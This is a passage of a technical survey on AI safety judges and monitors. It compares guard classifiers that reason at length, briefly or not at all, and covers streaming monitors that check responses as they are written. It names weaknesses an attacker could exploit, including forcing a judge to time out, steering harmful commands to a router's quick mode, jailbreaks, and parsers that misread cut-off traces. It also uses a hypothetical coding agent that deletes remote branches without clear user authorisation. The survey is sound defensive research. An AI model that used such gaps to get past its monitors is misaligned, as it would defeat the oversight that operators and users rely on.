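The budget probabilities *P*ⱼ also need to be chosen differently for a judge. Qi and colleagues use simple ones, such as equal weights. A judge's developer could instead use the measured frequency of timeouts at each length. But a judge can perform well on average across budgets and still give bad verdicts at one of them, and an attacker who can influence when the judge runs out of time would aim for that budget. The developer could guard against this by setting a minimum accuracy for each budget.

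No published guard model appears to combine these elements. The *AdaGuard* model described above learns whether to reason at all. An unrelated guard with the same name (*AdaGuard*, 2026) learns from rewards for complete responses. *RealGuard* trains hidden reasoning steps by gradually replacing a written rationale with them. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates calibrated risk from partial text, but that text is the answer being judged, not the judge's own reasoning.

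## Safety classifiers with long, short and no reasoning

If a safety judge did equally well without reasoning, it would have no long trace to interrupt. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA tested this in *Safety Through Reasoning* by training guard models that differed mainly in how much they wrote before the verdict. They fine-tuned every model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts and responses. One version learned to output only the labels. Another learned to reason first, from traces in which a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, explained the correct labels in an average of 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. A further version learned from the same traces after DeepSeek-R1 had condensed each one into a single sentence of about 15 tokens.

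The table gives average F1 scores. The custom policies are rules that the model first sees at test time, such as a ban on tax advice or a video game's tolerance for slurs.

| Guard model | Ordinary benchmarks | Custom policies | Extra time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 | none |
| One sentence | 0.841 | 0.854 | 34.9% |
| Full traces | 0.841 | 0.878 | 170.7% |

On ordinary benchmarks, classifiers scored as well with one sentence of reasoning as with fifteen. Reasoning improved scores by only 0.009 over no reasoning, while scores for the same model typically varied by less than 0.005 between runs. The effect also varied by dataset, with full traces raising the score on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 0.724 to 0.793 but lowering it on the responses in the Aegis 2.0 dataset from 0.812 to 0.770.

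Long traces appear to help more on custom policies, but the evidence comes mostly from one benchmark and one base model. Nearly all of the gain was on CoSA, where the scores were 0.818 without reasoning, 0.837 with one sentence and 0.882 with full traces. On the other benchmark, DynaGuard, the scores were 0.871, 0.876 and 0.876. When Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller base model, Gemma-3-4B, the custom-policy averages were 0.831, 0.840 and 0.834, so full traces no longer scored higher than one sentence.

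The baseline took 0.019 seconds per item, so full reasoning traces took about 0.05 seconds and one-sentence reasoning about 0.026. These are averages for eight GPUs processing many items at once, so a verdict on a single command would take longer.

### One model with two modes

Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a dual-mode model, which can answer with or without reasoning. Half of its training examples included a reasoning trace, and a marker at the start of each input indicated whether to reason. On ordinary benchmarks, the model scored 0.846 with reasoning and 0.847 without. On custom policies, it scored 0.868 with reasoning and 0.855 without.

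Even with reasoning off, the dual-mode model beat the model trained only on labels (0.832), at about the same speed. Some of the benefit of reasoning seems to come from training, because a model trained to explain labels assigns them better even when it writes no explanation. This also applies to the moderation dataset where full traces helped so much. The dual-mode model scored 0.796 there with reasoning off.

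A dual-mode judge can give a fast verdict first. The system runs it with reasoning off, stores the verdict, and then runs it again with reasoning on. If time runs out during the second run, the system uses the stored verdict. In the branch example, the system would have an allow or block verdict almost immediately, while the judge was still reasoning about what "old branches" means. Claude Code's auto mode also puts a fast verdict before a reasoned one.

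The system doesn't need to keep a second model in memory, but in NVIDIA's design it has to process the material twice. The marker comes before the material, so cached results from one mode can't be reused in the other. Putting the marker after the material would let the two runs share a cache, but a developer would have to train and test a model with the marker in that position.

The second run is also not always worth waiting for. On average, it added nothing under the policies the model was trained on, and Sreedhar and colleagues suggest turning on reasoning only when the policy is new or has changed.

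When the two verdicts differ, the reasoned one may be worse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) compared classifiers with reasoning on and off. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but when they set a fine-tuned safety classifier's threshold to block at most 1% of harmless items, it caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. This matches Na's finding at the same false-positive rate.

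The disadvantage shrank as more false alarms were allowed, so it matters more for a chatbot with millions of harmless messages than for branch deletion, where a needless block does little harm. In tests on detecting made-up information, averaging the scores from the two modes usually did at least as well as the better mode. On one dataset of questions about Covid-19, recall at the 1% false-alarm limit was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. A system that has already run the fast mode could therefore keep its score and combine it with the later one, though this would need to be tested on safety verdicts.

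### LeanGuard and the case against reasoning

Na argues that guard models may not need to reason at all. Besides the small model that scored the same with and without reasoning, Na trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder that reads the whole input in one pass and outputs labels without writing any text. LeanGuard averaged 82.90 out of 100 on detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. GuardReasoner, a published guard that writes out its reasoning and was trained on the same data, averaged 82.05 with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion. LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of GuardReasoner's computation.

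This comparison changes both the type of model and the reasoning, as Na acknowledges, so it shows only that a small classifier can be good enough. Training the same base model with and without reasoning gives cleaner evidence. Reasoning reduced the score of T5-base, an older and smaller model, from 80.02 to 72.97. Na treats this as supporting evidence only, because T5's errors while generating text may have caused much of the drop.

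Na also tested how wrong training labels, which are common in safety data, affect LeanGuard. With 10% of the labels corrupted, its score fell from 83.04 to 82.16, still level with GuardReasoner-1B trained on clean labels. With 30% corrupted, it was 80.56. Na takes this as evidence against the belief that heavier reasoning guards are more robust. The test does show that LeanGuard tolerates bad labels, but it can't show whether reasoning guards tolerate them less well, because the only other model tested was a T5 that also did no reasoning.

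Na's most important caveat is that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. One sign is that LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner-1B even when it could read only 512 tokens of each item. A coding agent's session can be far longer, and the message that authorises deleting the remote branches could be anywhere in it.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some guard models reason without generating tokens. At each step, they work directly on their internal state, a vector (list) of thousands of numbers. A vector can carry more information than a token, so a few steps may replace hundreds of tokens.

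*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) introduces CoLaGuard, which feeds its internal state back in six times before it answers. *RealGuard* does the same but checks after each step whether to stop. Its 8-billion-parameter version takes 1.6 steps on average. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, which adds 32 learned placeholders to the input and processes them all in one pass rather than in a sequence of steps. Eight are for the case that the prompt is safe, eight are for the case that it is unsafe, and sixteen are for weighing the two.

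The table compares each guard with one that reasons in text. The F1 scores come from different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Guard, 8 billion parameters | F1, vectors | F1, text | Seconds per item, vectors | Seconds per item, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard | 83.78 | 83.77 | 0.34 | 4.41 |
| RealGuard | 84.91 | 83.95 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| LR-Guard, on WildGuardMix | 88.87 | 89.10 | 0.51 | 9.82 |

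LR-Guard beat its teacher, a text-reasoning guard, in six of nine combinations of training and test data. The times also depend on how many items the guard handles together. RealGuard's times are for batches of eight, and LR-Guard's are for one item at a time. In batches of 50, LR-Guard's teacher takes 0.66 seconds per item instead of 9.82. Batching improves throughput but doesn't necessarily make any single verdict arrive sooner.

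*RealGuard* also includes a test that seems to contradict Na. Further training the same 8-billion-parameter guard on labels alone gave a score of 82.95, while the full method gave 85.02. The label-only version was no faster, at 0.068 seconds. But it scored below the original guard's 83.95, so part of the two-point gap may reflect damage from label-only training rather than a benefit of reasoning.

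### Interrupting a guard that writes no reasoning

Sai and colleagues cut short the reasoning of a fully trained guard, CoLaGuard, by making it answer in fewer than the six steps it was trained to use.

| Steps before the verdict | F1 | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.92 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 82.31 | 0.256 |
| 4 | 82.43 | 0.294 |
| 6 | 83.78 | 0.342 |

This is close to what an interruptible judge should do. Every cut leaves a usable verdict, and later verdicts are better on average, though only slightly between two steps and four. Sai and colleagues conclude that each step contributes to the decision. The early scores may also be lower because the finished model had little training in answering after fewer steps. Training it to answer at every step, as Gan and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions, might raise them.

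However, there is little time to save, because all six steps together take about 0.11 seconds, less than half the time the guard spends reading the input and writing the labels. LR-Guard gives its one-word verdict after 0.07 seconds when it handles one item at a time. Most of the remaining 0.44 seconds is spent writing a formatted answer that quotes the unsafe phrases, so a system with a tight deadline should read the one-word verdict as soon as it appears. With guards this fast, a deadline measured in seconds would rarely cut off the reasoning. Dropped connections and overloaded servers would be more likely to cause a missing verdict.

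The main disadvantage of reasoning in vectors is that an interrupted judge leaves no readable partial reasoning. If a judge that reasons in text stops halfway through the branch example, an operator can see that it hadn't considered remote branches. A second model can also give a verdict from the unfinished text, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Neither is possible with vectors, because people can't read them and another model can't normally use them.

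RealGuard and LR-Guard can both produce an explanation on request after the verdict, but it doesn't reliably show how the guard reached that verdict. One annotator compared 100 of LR-Guard's reconstructed traces with those of its teacher. In 72 cases, all three parts of the reasoning matched the teacher's in meaning, and in 15 the reconstructed conclusion differed from the guard's verdict. In one example from *RealGuard*, a chatbot had told a user that "digoxen" (presumably digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in overdose) is not fatal. The guard passed the answer, and its explanation described the answer as factual.

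### Policies that the judge reads at run time

OpenAI's main argument for reasoning is flexibility. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy it enforces. It infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining it. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, instead take a written policy together with the content and reason about how the policy applies to the content. OpenAI recommends them when a harm is new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, labelled examples are scarce, or good labels with explanations matter more than speed.

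OpenAI's internal version is called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Adjusting a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a hard internal test in which the model has to apply several policies to each item and get every label right.

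| Model | All labels right, internal test | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, the general model behind the larger safeguard | 32.5% | 76.7 |

The gain from 32.5% to 46.3% shows that training a model to apply policies helps a lot. It doesn't show that reasoning helps, because every model in the table reasons. The safeguard models have low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings, but OpenAI reports separate scores for each setting only on a general-knowledge test. Engineers therefore can't use these results to estimate how much accuracy a judge would lose if its reasoning were cut short.

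OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning takes too much time and computation to run on everything. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews. In some cases it also lets the user continue while Safety Reasoner is still working, and intervenes if the content turns out to be unsafe. That can work for a chatbot's answer, which the company can withdraw, but not for the branch deletion, because a block is useless once the command has run.

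OpenAI and Na disagree less than they seem to. Na's results are for fixed labels with more than 100,000 training examples, where OpenAI also expects an ordinary classifier to do well. OpenAI's argument is about policies for which nobody has collected such examples yet. A coding agent's judge falls between these cases because its rule against deleting remote branches may stay the same for months, but what the user has authorised is different in every session.

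### Reasoning and adversarial prompts

Reasoning might also matter more when somebody is trying to fool the judge. *RealGuard* compares guards on 3,095 adversarial items, many of them jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. GuardReasoner, which reasons in text, scored 92.0, 94.0 and 93.6 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. RealGuard scored 89.2, 94.1 and 92.6, so it was behind at 1 and 8 billion, although its ordinary scores were higher than GuardReasoner's at all three sizes. CoLaGuard scored 88.2 with 8 billion parameters, although it matched GuardReasoner's ordinary average in its own tests.

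LR-Guard is an exception to this pattern. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, it scored 97.9, and its teacher, which reasons in text, scored 97.6. A guard that reasons in vectors can therefore withstand attacks, but an average over ordinary benchmarks doesn't show whether a particular guard will.

None of these comparisons includes the same guard trained without reasoning, so they can't show whether reasoning itself protects against attacks. Sreedhar and colleagues made that comparison and report that reasoning helped most on harder benchmarks. On the responses in XSTest, which tests for excessive caution, full traces raised the score from 0.879 to 0.938. Most of that gain didn't require a long trace at run time, since the score was 0.923 with one sentence of reasoning and 0.925 for the dual-mode model with reasoning off.

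### Training on short traces and cutting long ones

For NVIDIA's one-sentence result, Sreedhar and colleagues trained a separate model on summaries that DeepSeek-R1 wrote with the full trace and the correct label available, so the model's one sentence could contain the decisive reason. For the branch deletion, that sentence might be "The command deletes shared branches that the user did not clearly ask to delete." They never stopped a long trace after its first sentence, so their result doesn't justify stopping every judge there. A judge trained on long traces might begin with "The user wants to clean up old branches," which doesn't support a verdict.

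A token limit can even prevent a reasoning model from returning any score. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three commercial reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) for safety scores with a limit of 16 tokens, about the length of NVIDIA's single sentence. As in the ten-token *SLMJury* test, reasoning used up the limit, and no model returned a valid score in 100 attempts. The scoring software treated the empty replies as a default score, which hid the failure.

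Leong also measured the token limit at which half of o3's replies contained a valid score. It was 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 for harmful ones with an attack string attached. The attack prompts were also longer, so harmfulness may not be the cause of the difference. Even so, an engineer who sets the limit using harmless messages could get a judge that fails mainly on attacks.

Chegini and colleagues came closer to testing real interruptions. They took a checkpoint verdict after every token, as a probability that the text was unsafe. For one harmless message, this probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average over all the false alarms also rose steadily. An earlier verdict would have been better on many of these items, but the researchers had selected them because they ended in false alarms, so the average had to end high. It also doesn't show how many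 harmful items stopping early would miss.

An engineer can fill this gap with a fairly simple experiment. They would cut off a long-trace judge after one sentence, force a verdict, and compare it with the verdicts of a judge trained to write one sentence and a dual-mode judge with reasoning off. All three should see the same commands, including adversarial ones and ones that depend on new policies. Until then, a judge trained to answer briefly or one with reasoning off is a better-tested source of an early verdict than the first sentence of a long trace.

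## SLMJury: ten-token verdicts against reasoned verdicts

Guard models often lost little accuracy when their developers trained them to reason briefly or not at all. *SLMJury* makes a similar comparison for judges that mark other models' work. Sixteen small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, marked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning as correct or incorrect. Each judge could generate at most 10 tokens in one setting and 8,192 in the other. Each made 64,824 judgments per setting, because two student models each attempted 32,412 problems from eight datasets.

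### A judge as a function of its budget

The paper describes a judge with a budget of *B* tokens as three steps in a row:

$$f^{(B)} = \text{PARSE} \circ D_B \circ T_B$$

*T*_B produces the prompt, *D*_B generates at most *B* tokens, and PARSE searches the result for a verdict. The output is Correct, Incorrect or Undefined, where Undefined means PARSE found no verdict. The researchers count Undefined outputs as errors and also report how often they occur. A live system would use the default verdict in these cases.

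The prompt also changes with the budget. Judges are told to answer in exactly one word when they have 10 tokens, and to give an explanation followed by a verdict when they have 8,192. Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning, run with reasoning switched off at 10 tokens. The judges are therefore closer to contract algorithms than to interrupted ones, and none of the ten-token verdicts comes from a trace that was cut short.

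Three versions of Phi-4 used up all ten tokens on reasoning because they can't switch it off. SLMJury therefore tested them only at 8,192 tokens and compared the two budgets for the other 13 judges. Had Phi-4-Reasoning stayed in the comparison, it would have scored 0% at 10 tokens and 88.2% at 8,192, the widest gap in the study. The results below apply only to judges that have a working quick mode. Even at 8,192 tokens, Phi-4-mini-Reasoning gave no readable verdict in 1.7% of its judgments, or about 1,100 times.

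PARSE would be risky to use on interrupted judges. If it finds no clearly marked verdict, it takes the last "correct" or "incorrect" in the text as the verdict. A trace cut off after "I need to check whether this is correct" would count as Correct. A safety system should accept only a marked verdict and treat everything else as missing.

### Mathematics and general reasoning

Quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges on mathematics, while reasoned verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at 10 tokens and then at 8,192. GSM-Plus contains altered school word problems, and WinoGrande asks which of two things a sentence refers to.

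| Judge | GSM-Plus | WinoGrande | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 39.6 → 67.5 | 48.6 → 70.5 | 43.2 → 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.0 → 85.5 | 58.5 → 65.7 | 77.7 → 76.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7 → 91.6 | 71.4 → 94.6 | 87.6 → 87.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.2 → 91.6 | 93.2 → 94.7 | 89.5 → 87.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97.0 → 90.3 | 93.9 → 92.7 | 89.6 → 87.2 |

Reasoning can help a model on one dataset and hurt it on another. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B lost 6 points on GSM-Plus and gained 23 on WinoGrande. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, only because GSM-Plus and one general dataset, HellaSwag, supply 64% of the judgments. If all eight datasets counted equally, it would score 85.2% at 10 tokens and 89.7% at 8,192. A safety judge's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of commands in the test set, so a designer should compare token budgets separately for each kind of command.

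The effect of reasoning also varied with the judge's size. The five judges that did better with reasoning on mathematics all have 3 billion parameters or fewer, while every larger judge did worse. The researchers found from Qwen2.5-3B's errors that it tended to follow the student's plausible steps to a wrong conclusion instead of checking the final answer. With reasoning, its accuracy on competition problems fell from 91.3% to 79.5%, which contradicts the doubling schedule's assumption that more time never makes a verdict worse.

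The general-reasoning result is less convincing. The researchers attribute Qwen3-4B's 23-point gain on WinoGrande to the step-by-step thinking the dataset requires. But the judge's prompt already contains the right answer, and in ten tokens the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.9% and the larger Qwen3-8B 93.8%. Qwen3-4B may just be bad at ten-token verdicts in this format. Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 24 points on TruthfulQA, also started from a very low score. For the strongest judges, reasoning changed accuracy on the general datasets by less than 2 points in either direction.

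### Reasoning judges that compare two answers

Two other studies found that reasoning helps most in mathematics and coding. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. They presented every pair in both orders, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, they also tried two aids that take less compute than reasoning. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent, including its accuracy with these aids.

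| Category | No reasoning | Reference answer | Written rubric | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1 | 85.7 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on three benchmarks of paired responses, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The "non-reasoning" judges still wrote a short explanation before the verdict. Reasoning again helped most in mathematics and coding, while judgments on safety and knowledge questions improved little or got worse.

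One example in SLMJury is a question about how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The judge without reasoning preferred the more detailed response, which had miscounted. The reasoning judge worked out 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the correct response. On a medical question, however, the reasoning judge brought in irrelevant considerations and rejected the correct response, which the judge without reasoning had chosen.

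### Why the results conflict

Model size can't be the main explanation, because Qwen3-4B appears in all three studies. Reasoning lowered its accuracy on GSM-Plus by 6 points and raised it on RewardBench's mathematics and code by 19.

The most likely cause is the reference answer. In *SLMJury*, the prompt includes the correct answer and an instruction to look only at the student's final answer. Marking a mathematics problem then mostly means checking whether two numbers match, and long reasoning adds opportunities for error. The other two studies don't give the judge a reference answer by default, so it has to work out which response is right.

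Jayarao and colleagues partly tested this explanation. On mathematics and code, giving the 4-billion-parameter model a reference answer closed about 45% of the gap between its scores without and with reasoning. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the references, so some may have been wrong, and reliably correct ones might have closed more of the gap. The researchers didn't test reasoning and a reference together, which would show whether reasoning becomes harmful once the judge has the answer.

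When a judge compares pairs, reasoning can also reduce errors caused by the order of the responses. When the two responses in the mathematics and code pairs were swapped, Qwen3-4B kept its choice on 76% of pairs without reasoning and 96% with it. A judge that rules on one item at a time doesn't make this kind of error, so reasoning can't improve its accuracy in this way.

### Choosing which items get reasoning

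If reasoning helps on only some items, a system can reserve it for those, but it can't leave the choice to the judge. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen3 judges to state whether they needed to reason about an item, the output was yes more than 99% of the time.

They instead built RACER, a small separate network called a router. It reads a numerical summary of the question and the two responses and decides whether the judge should reason. For training, the researchers ran the judge in both modes on about 40,000 labelled pairs and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. Without its protection against changing data, the router solves

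$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(z,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(z,a)] \le C$$

where π is the routing rule, *z* the item and *a* the chosen mode. The reward *r* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The cost *c* is measured relative to judging without reasoning, so *C* = 2 allows twice that cost on average. If reasoning costs six times as much, the router can use it on 20% of items.

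Training finds a threshold λ, and the router favours reasoning when the expected gain in accuracy per extra unit of compute exceeds λ. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a right verdict from 60% to 90% on one item using five extra units, and from 90% to 92% on another using two. The gains per unit are 0.06 and 0.01, so if λ is 0.03, only the first item gets reasoning.

In a test with two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one of them trained to reason, always reasoning gave 79.9% accuracy at 4.12 times the baseline compute. RACER reached 80.4% at 2.45 times. Reasoning on the same share of items as RACER, but choosing them at random, gave 75.0% at 2.88 times. RACER could beat always reasoning because it skipped reasoning on some items where reasoning makes the verdict worse.

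A router that chooses which items get reasoning can exceed its compute budget when the data change. On the safety dataset WildGuardMix, reasoning takes 3.4 times as much compute as not reasoning, so a budget of twice the no-reasoning compute covers reasoning on about 42% of items. On another dataset, OffsetBias, the ratio is 4.7, and reasoning on the same share would take 2.54 times the no-reasoning compute.

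RACER therefore trains for the worst data mix within a set distance of the training data, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In practice, it gives more weight to training items that it gets wrong and, separately, to items that are expensive:

$$w_i^{\text{reward}} \propto e^{-r_i/\tau}, \qquad w_i^{\text{cost}} \propto e^{c_i/\tau}$$

A smaller τ means stronger protection. At τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a right one, and at τ = 0.5 it counts 7.4 times as much. When the researchers trained on WildGuardMix and tested on OffsetBias, protecting the cost kept the router within a budget of 2 but lowered its accuracy. They switched cost protection off for their main benchmark results, so those results show only the effect of protecting the reward.

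### What applies to a safety judge

A safety judge rarely has a reference answer. In the branch example, the judge isn't told whether the deletion is acceptable, so *SLMJury*'s result on mathematics is weak evidence that it should answer quickly. A quick verdict may still be enough when the judge only has to match a command to a rule, such as a policy that forbids deleting remote branches. Deciding whether the user authorised an exception is more like judging without a reference, where reasoning helped.

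The RewardBench safety scores are more directly relevant. A written rubric raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 11 points, while reasoning raised it by less than 4. The rubrics describe what a good refusal contains and penalise refusing harmless requests. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 13 points from the rubric and almost nothing from reasoning, though the smallest model did worse with the rubric. These results suggest improving the written policy before lengthening the reasoning. But the task was to choose the better of two responses, so the scores don't measure the false-positive rate for single commands, and nobody tested the rubric together with reasoning.

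Whether a judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects matters more in safety than in marking. For the three best judges in *SLMJury*, 60 to 65% of the errors at 10 tokens were wrong solutions marked as correct. About 32% of all solutions were wrong, so Phi-4, which was 89.6% accurate, accepted roughly a fifth of the wrong solutions and rejected about 6% of the right ones. A safety judge with the same tendency would let through too many harmful commands, and its accuracy alone would not show this.

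Combining quick and reasoned verdicts may not help much. The best three-judge majority vote, with two quick judges and one reasoning judge, scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. The gain was small because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

Changing a judge's instructions can also affect its performance differently with and without reasoning. When told to be strict, Phi-4-mini lost 12 points with reasoning and just over 1 without. When told to be lenient, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 2 points with reasoning and 10 without. An operator who rewrites the policy should therefore retest the judge at every token budget it might have to work within.

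RACER would need changes before it could route safety verdicts. Its reward penalizes both kinds of error equally, and its budget limits the average cost over many items, not how long any one command waits. The worst case it uses to protect against changing data only reweights items already in the training set, so it can't include a new kind of attack. An attacker could also look for harmful commands that the router sends to the quick mode.

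### Between 10 and 8,192 tokens

SLMJury tests judges at only two token budgets, which give just the ends of a performance profile. Qwen3-4B scores 71% on WinoGrande at the smaller budget and 95% at the larger one. Between the two, its score could rise steadily, jump after 100 tokens or stay flat until 4,000, so these results don't show how well it would do if interrupted at 500 tokens.

Other experiments suggest that how accuracy changes with reasoning length depends on the task. In *LLM-as-Jev*, accuracy rose from 81.4% without reasoning to 94.8% with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but the steady rise began only beyond 512 tokens. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests judges on long videos, most of the gain came early. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 51.7% at its minimal reasoning setting, with an average output of 364 tokens, and 59.2% at the low setting, with 1,035. Nearly doubling the output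 again added only half a point. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), low and default reasoning effort gave almost the same accuracy, 96.4% and 96.5%, in classifying answers as accurate or not.

*SLMJury* suggests testing limits of 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens next. For a judge that may be interrupted, each limit should be tested in two ways. In one, the prompt announces the limit. In the other, the system cuts off an ordinary reasoning trace at the limit and forces a verdict.

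## Monitors that judge a response while it is being written

A monitor that reads a chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it can judge only the beginning, or prefix. After every token, it can raise an alarm or wait for more text. Waiting usually makes the verdict more accurate, but the user may read harmful text in the meantime. In the branch example, the monitor can safely wait until the agent is about to run the command that deletes the branches.

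Most moderation models judge finished answers, but some tools run such a model repeatedly on the growing prefix. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can work. The researchers trained classifiers on whole responses, then ran them after every token. The table compares these classifiers with their Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained to judge prefixes. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100.

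| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary classifier, whole responses | Ordinary classifier, prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The largest ordinary classifier caught 98% of harmful responses when judging prefixes, but it also flagged 37% of harmless ones, compared with 7% when it judged whole responses. Li and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the classifier having learned to judge only complete text. The number of checks probably contributes too. Harmless responses in their data average about 216 words, so the classifier has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm instead of one.

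### The Streaming Content Monitor

To train a monitor that judges unfinished responses, Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with every token labelled as harmful or harmless. A language model first labelled each sentence, and the researchers kept only responses whose sentence labels agreed with the label for the whole response. Within harmful sentences, they then labelled content words, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful and function words, such as prepositions, as harmless.

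Li and colleagues' token labels are crude, since they mark "email" as harmful in a sentence about hacking someone's email. They still worked better than labelling every token of a harmful response as harmful. The 1.5-billion-parameter monitor got a macro F1 of 97.91 with their labels and 95.38 with the simpler ones.

During training, the monitor has two outputs. A token scorer estimates after each token how likely the response is to be harmful, and a holistic scorer rates the whole response once it is complete. Training minimises

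$$L=\alpha L_{\text{tok}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{hol}}+\beta L_{\text{logic}},\qquad L_{\text{logic}}=-\log\left(1-c_{\text{hol}}+c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}\right)$$

where *c*_hol is the holistic score and *c*_tok the highest token score. The first two terms penalise wrong labels for tokens and for whole responses. The third penalises a monitor that rates the response as harmful but none of its tokens. If the holistic score is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If both are 0.9, it is only 0.09. Without the holistic scorer, the largest monitor's macro F1 fell from 97.45 to 90.78.

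In use, the monitor needs only the token scorer. It stops the response once a set number of tokens, four in the main tests, have scored above a threshold. Raising the required number of tokens from one to ten increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.91.

The monitor checks a token slightly faster than a model of the same size writes one, so it can run alongside the chatbot about one token behind. But running a second model as large as the chatbot roughly doubles the computation. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) avoids this by training small probes to read safety scores from the chatbot's own internal states.

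### What the 18% average leaves out

Li and colleagues' main result is that their monitor reaches a macro F1 above 0.95 while reading, on average, 18% of the tokens in the harmful responses it stops. It has to read harmless responses to the end. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%, but in the worst case it raised the alarm only at the end. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words, which may already include the first steps of some instructions.

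The prompts may also make early detection easier than it would be elsewhere. Almost 99% of the harmful responses answer a harmful prompt, which the monitor can read. It then mostly has to detect whether the chatbot is complying or refusing. The first few words may be enough for that.

An agent's session can look harmless until the one command that does the damage, so how far into the session the alarm comes matters little. In the branch deletion case, an alarm 95% of the way through is early enough if it comes before the command runs.

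The monitor also did much worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the largest version had a macro F1 of 0.70 and caught only 43% of harmful responses, compared with 97% on FineHarm. Two older classifiers that Li and colleagues tested did even worse.

### One score per step and one threshold

Li and colleagues chose thresholds that gave the best F1 score. An operator may instead want to set a limit, such as interrupting no more than 5% of harmless responses. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe a simple monitor that does this, the CRC (conformal risk control) Monitor. Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a limit.

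After each step *t* (a token, a reasoning step or a conversation turn), a separate model gives a score *s*ₜ, its estimate of the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold λ. It therefore flags a response exactly when the response's lowest score is below λ, so only the lowest score matters for calibration.

To set λ, the operator collects *n* harmless responses and chooses the largest λ for which

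$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

where *R̂*(λ) is the share of these responses that the monitor would flag and ε is the limit. If it would flag *f* of them, the left side is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 1). In effect, the rule adds one more response and assumes it will be a false alarm.

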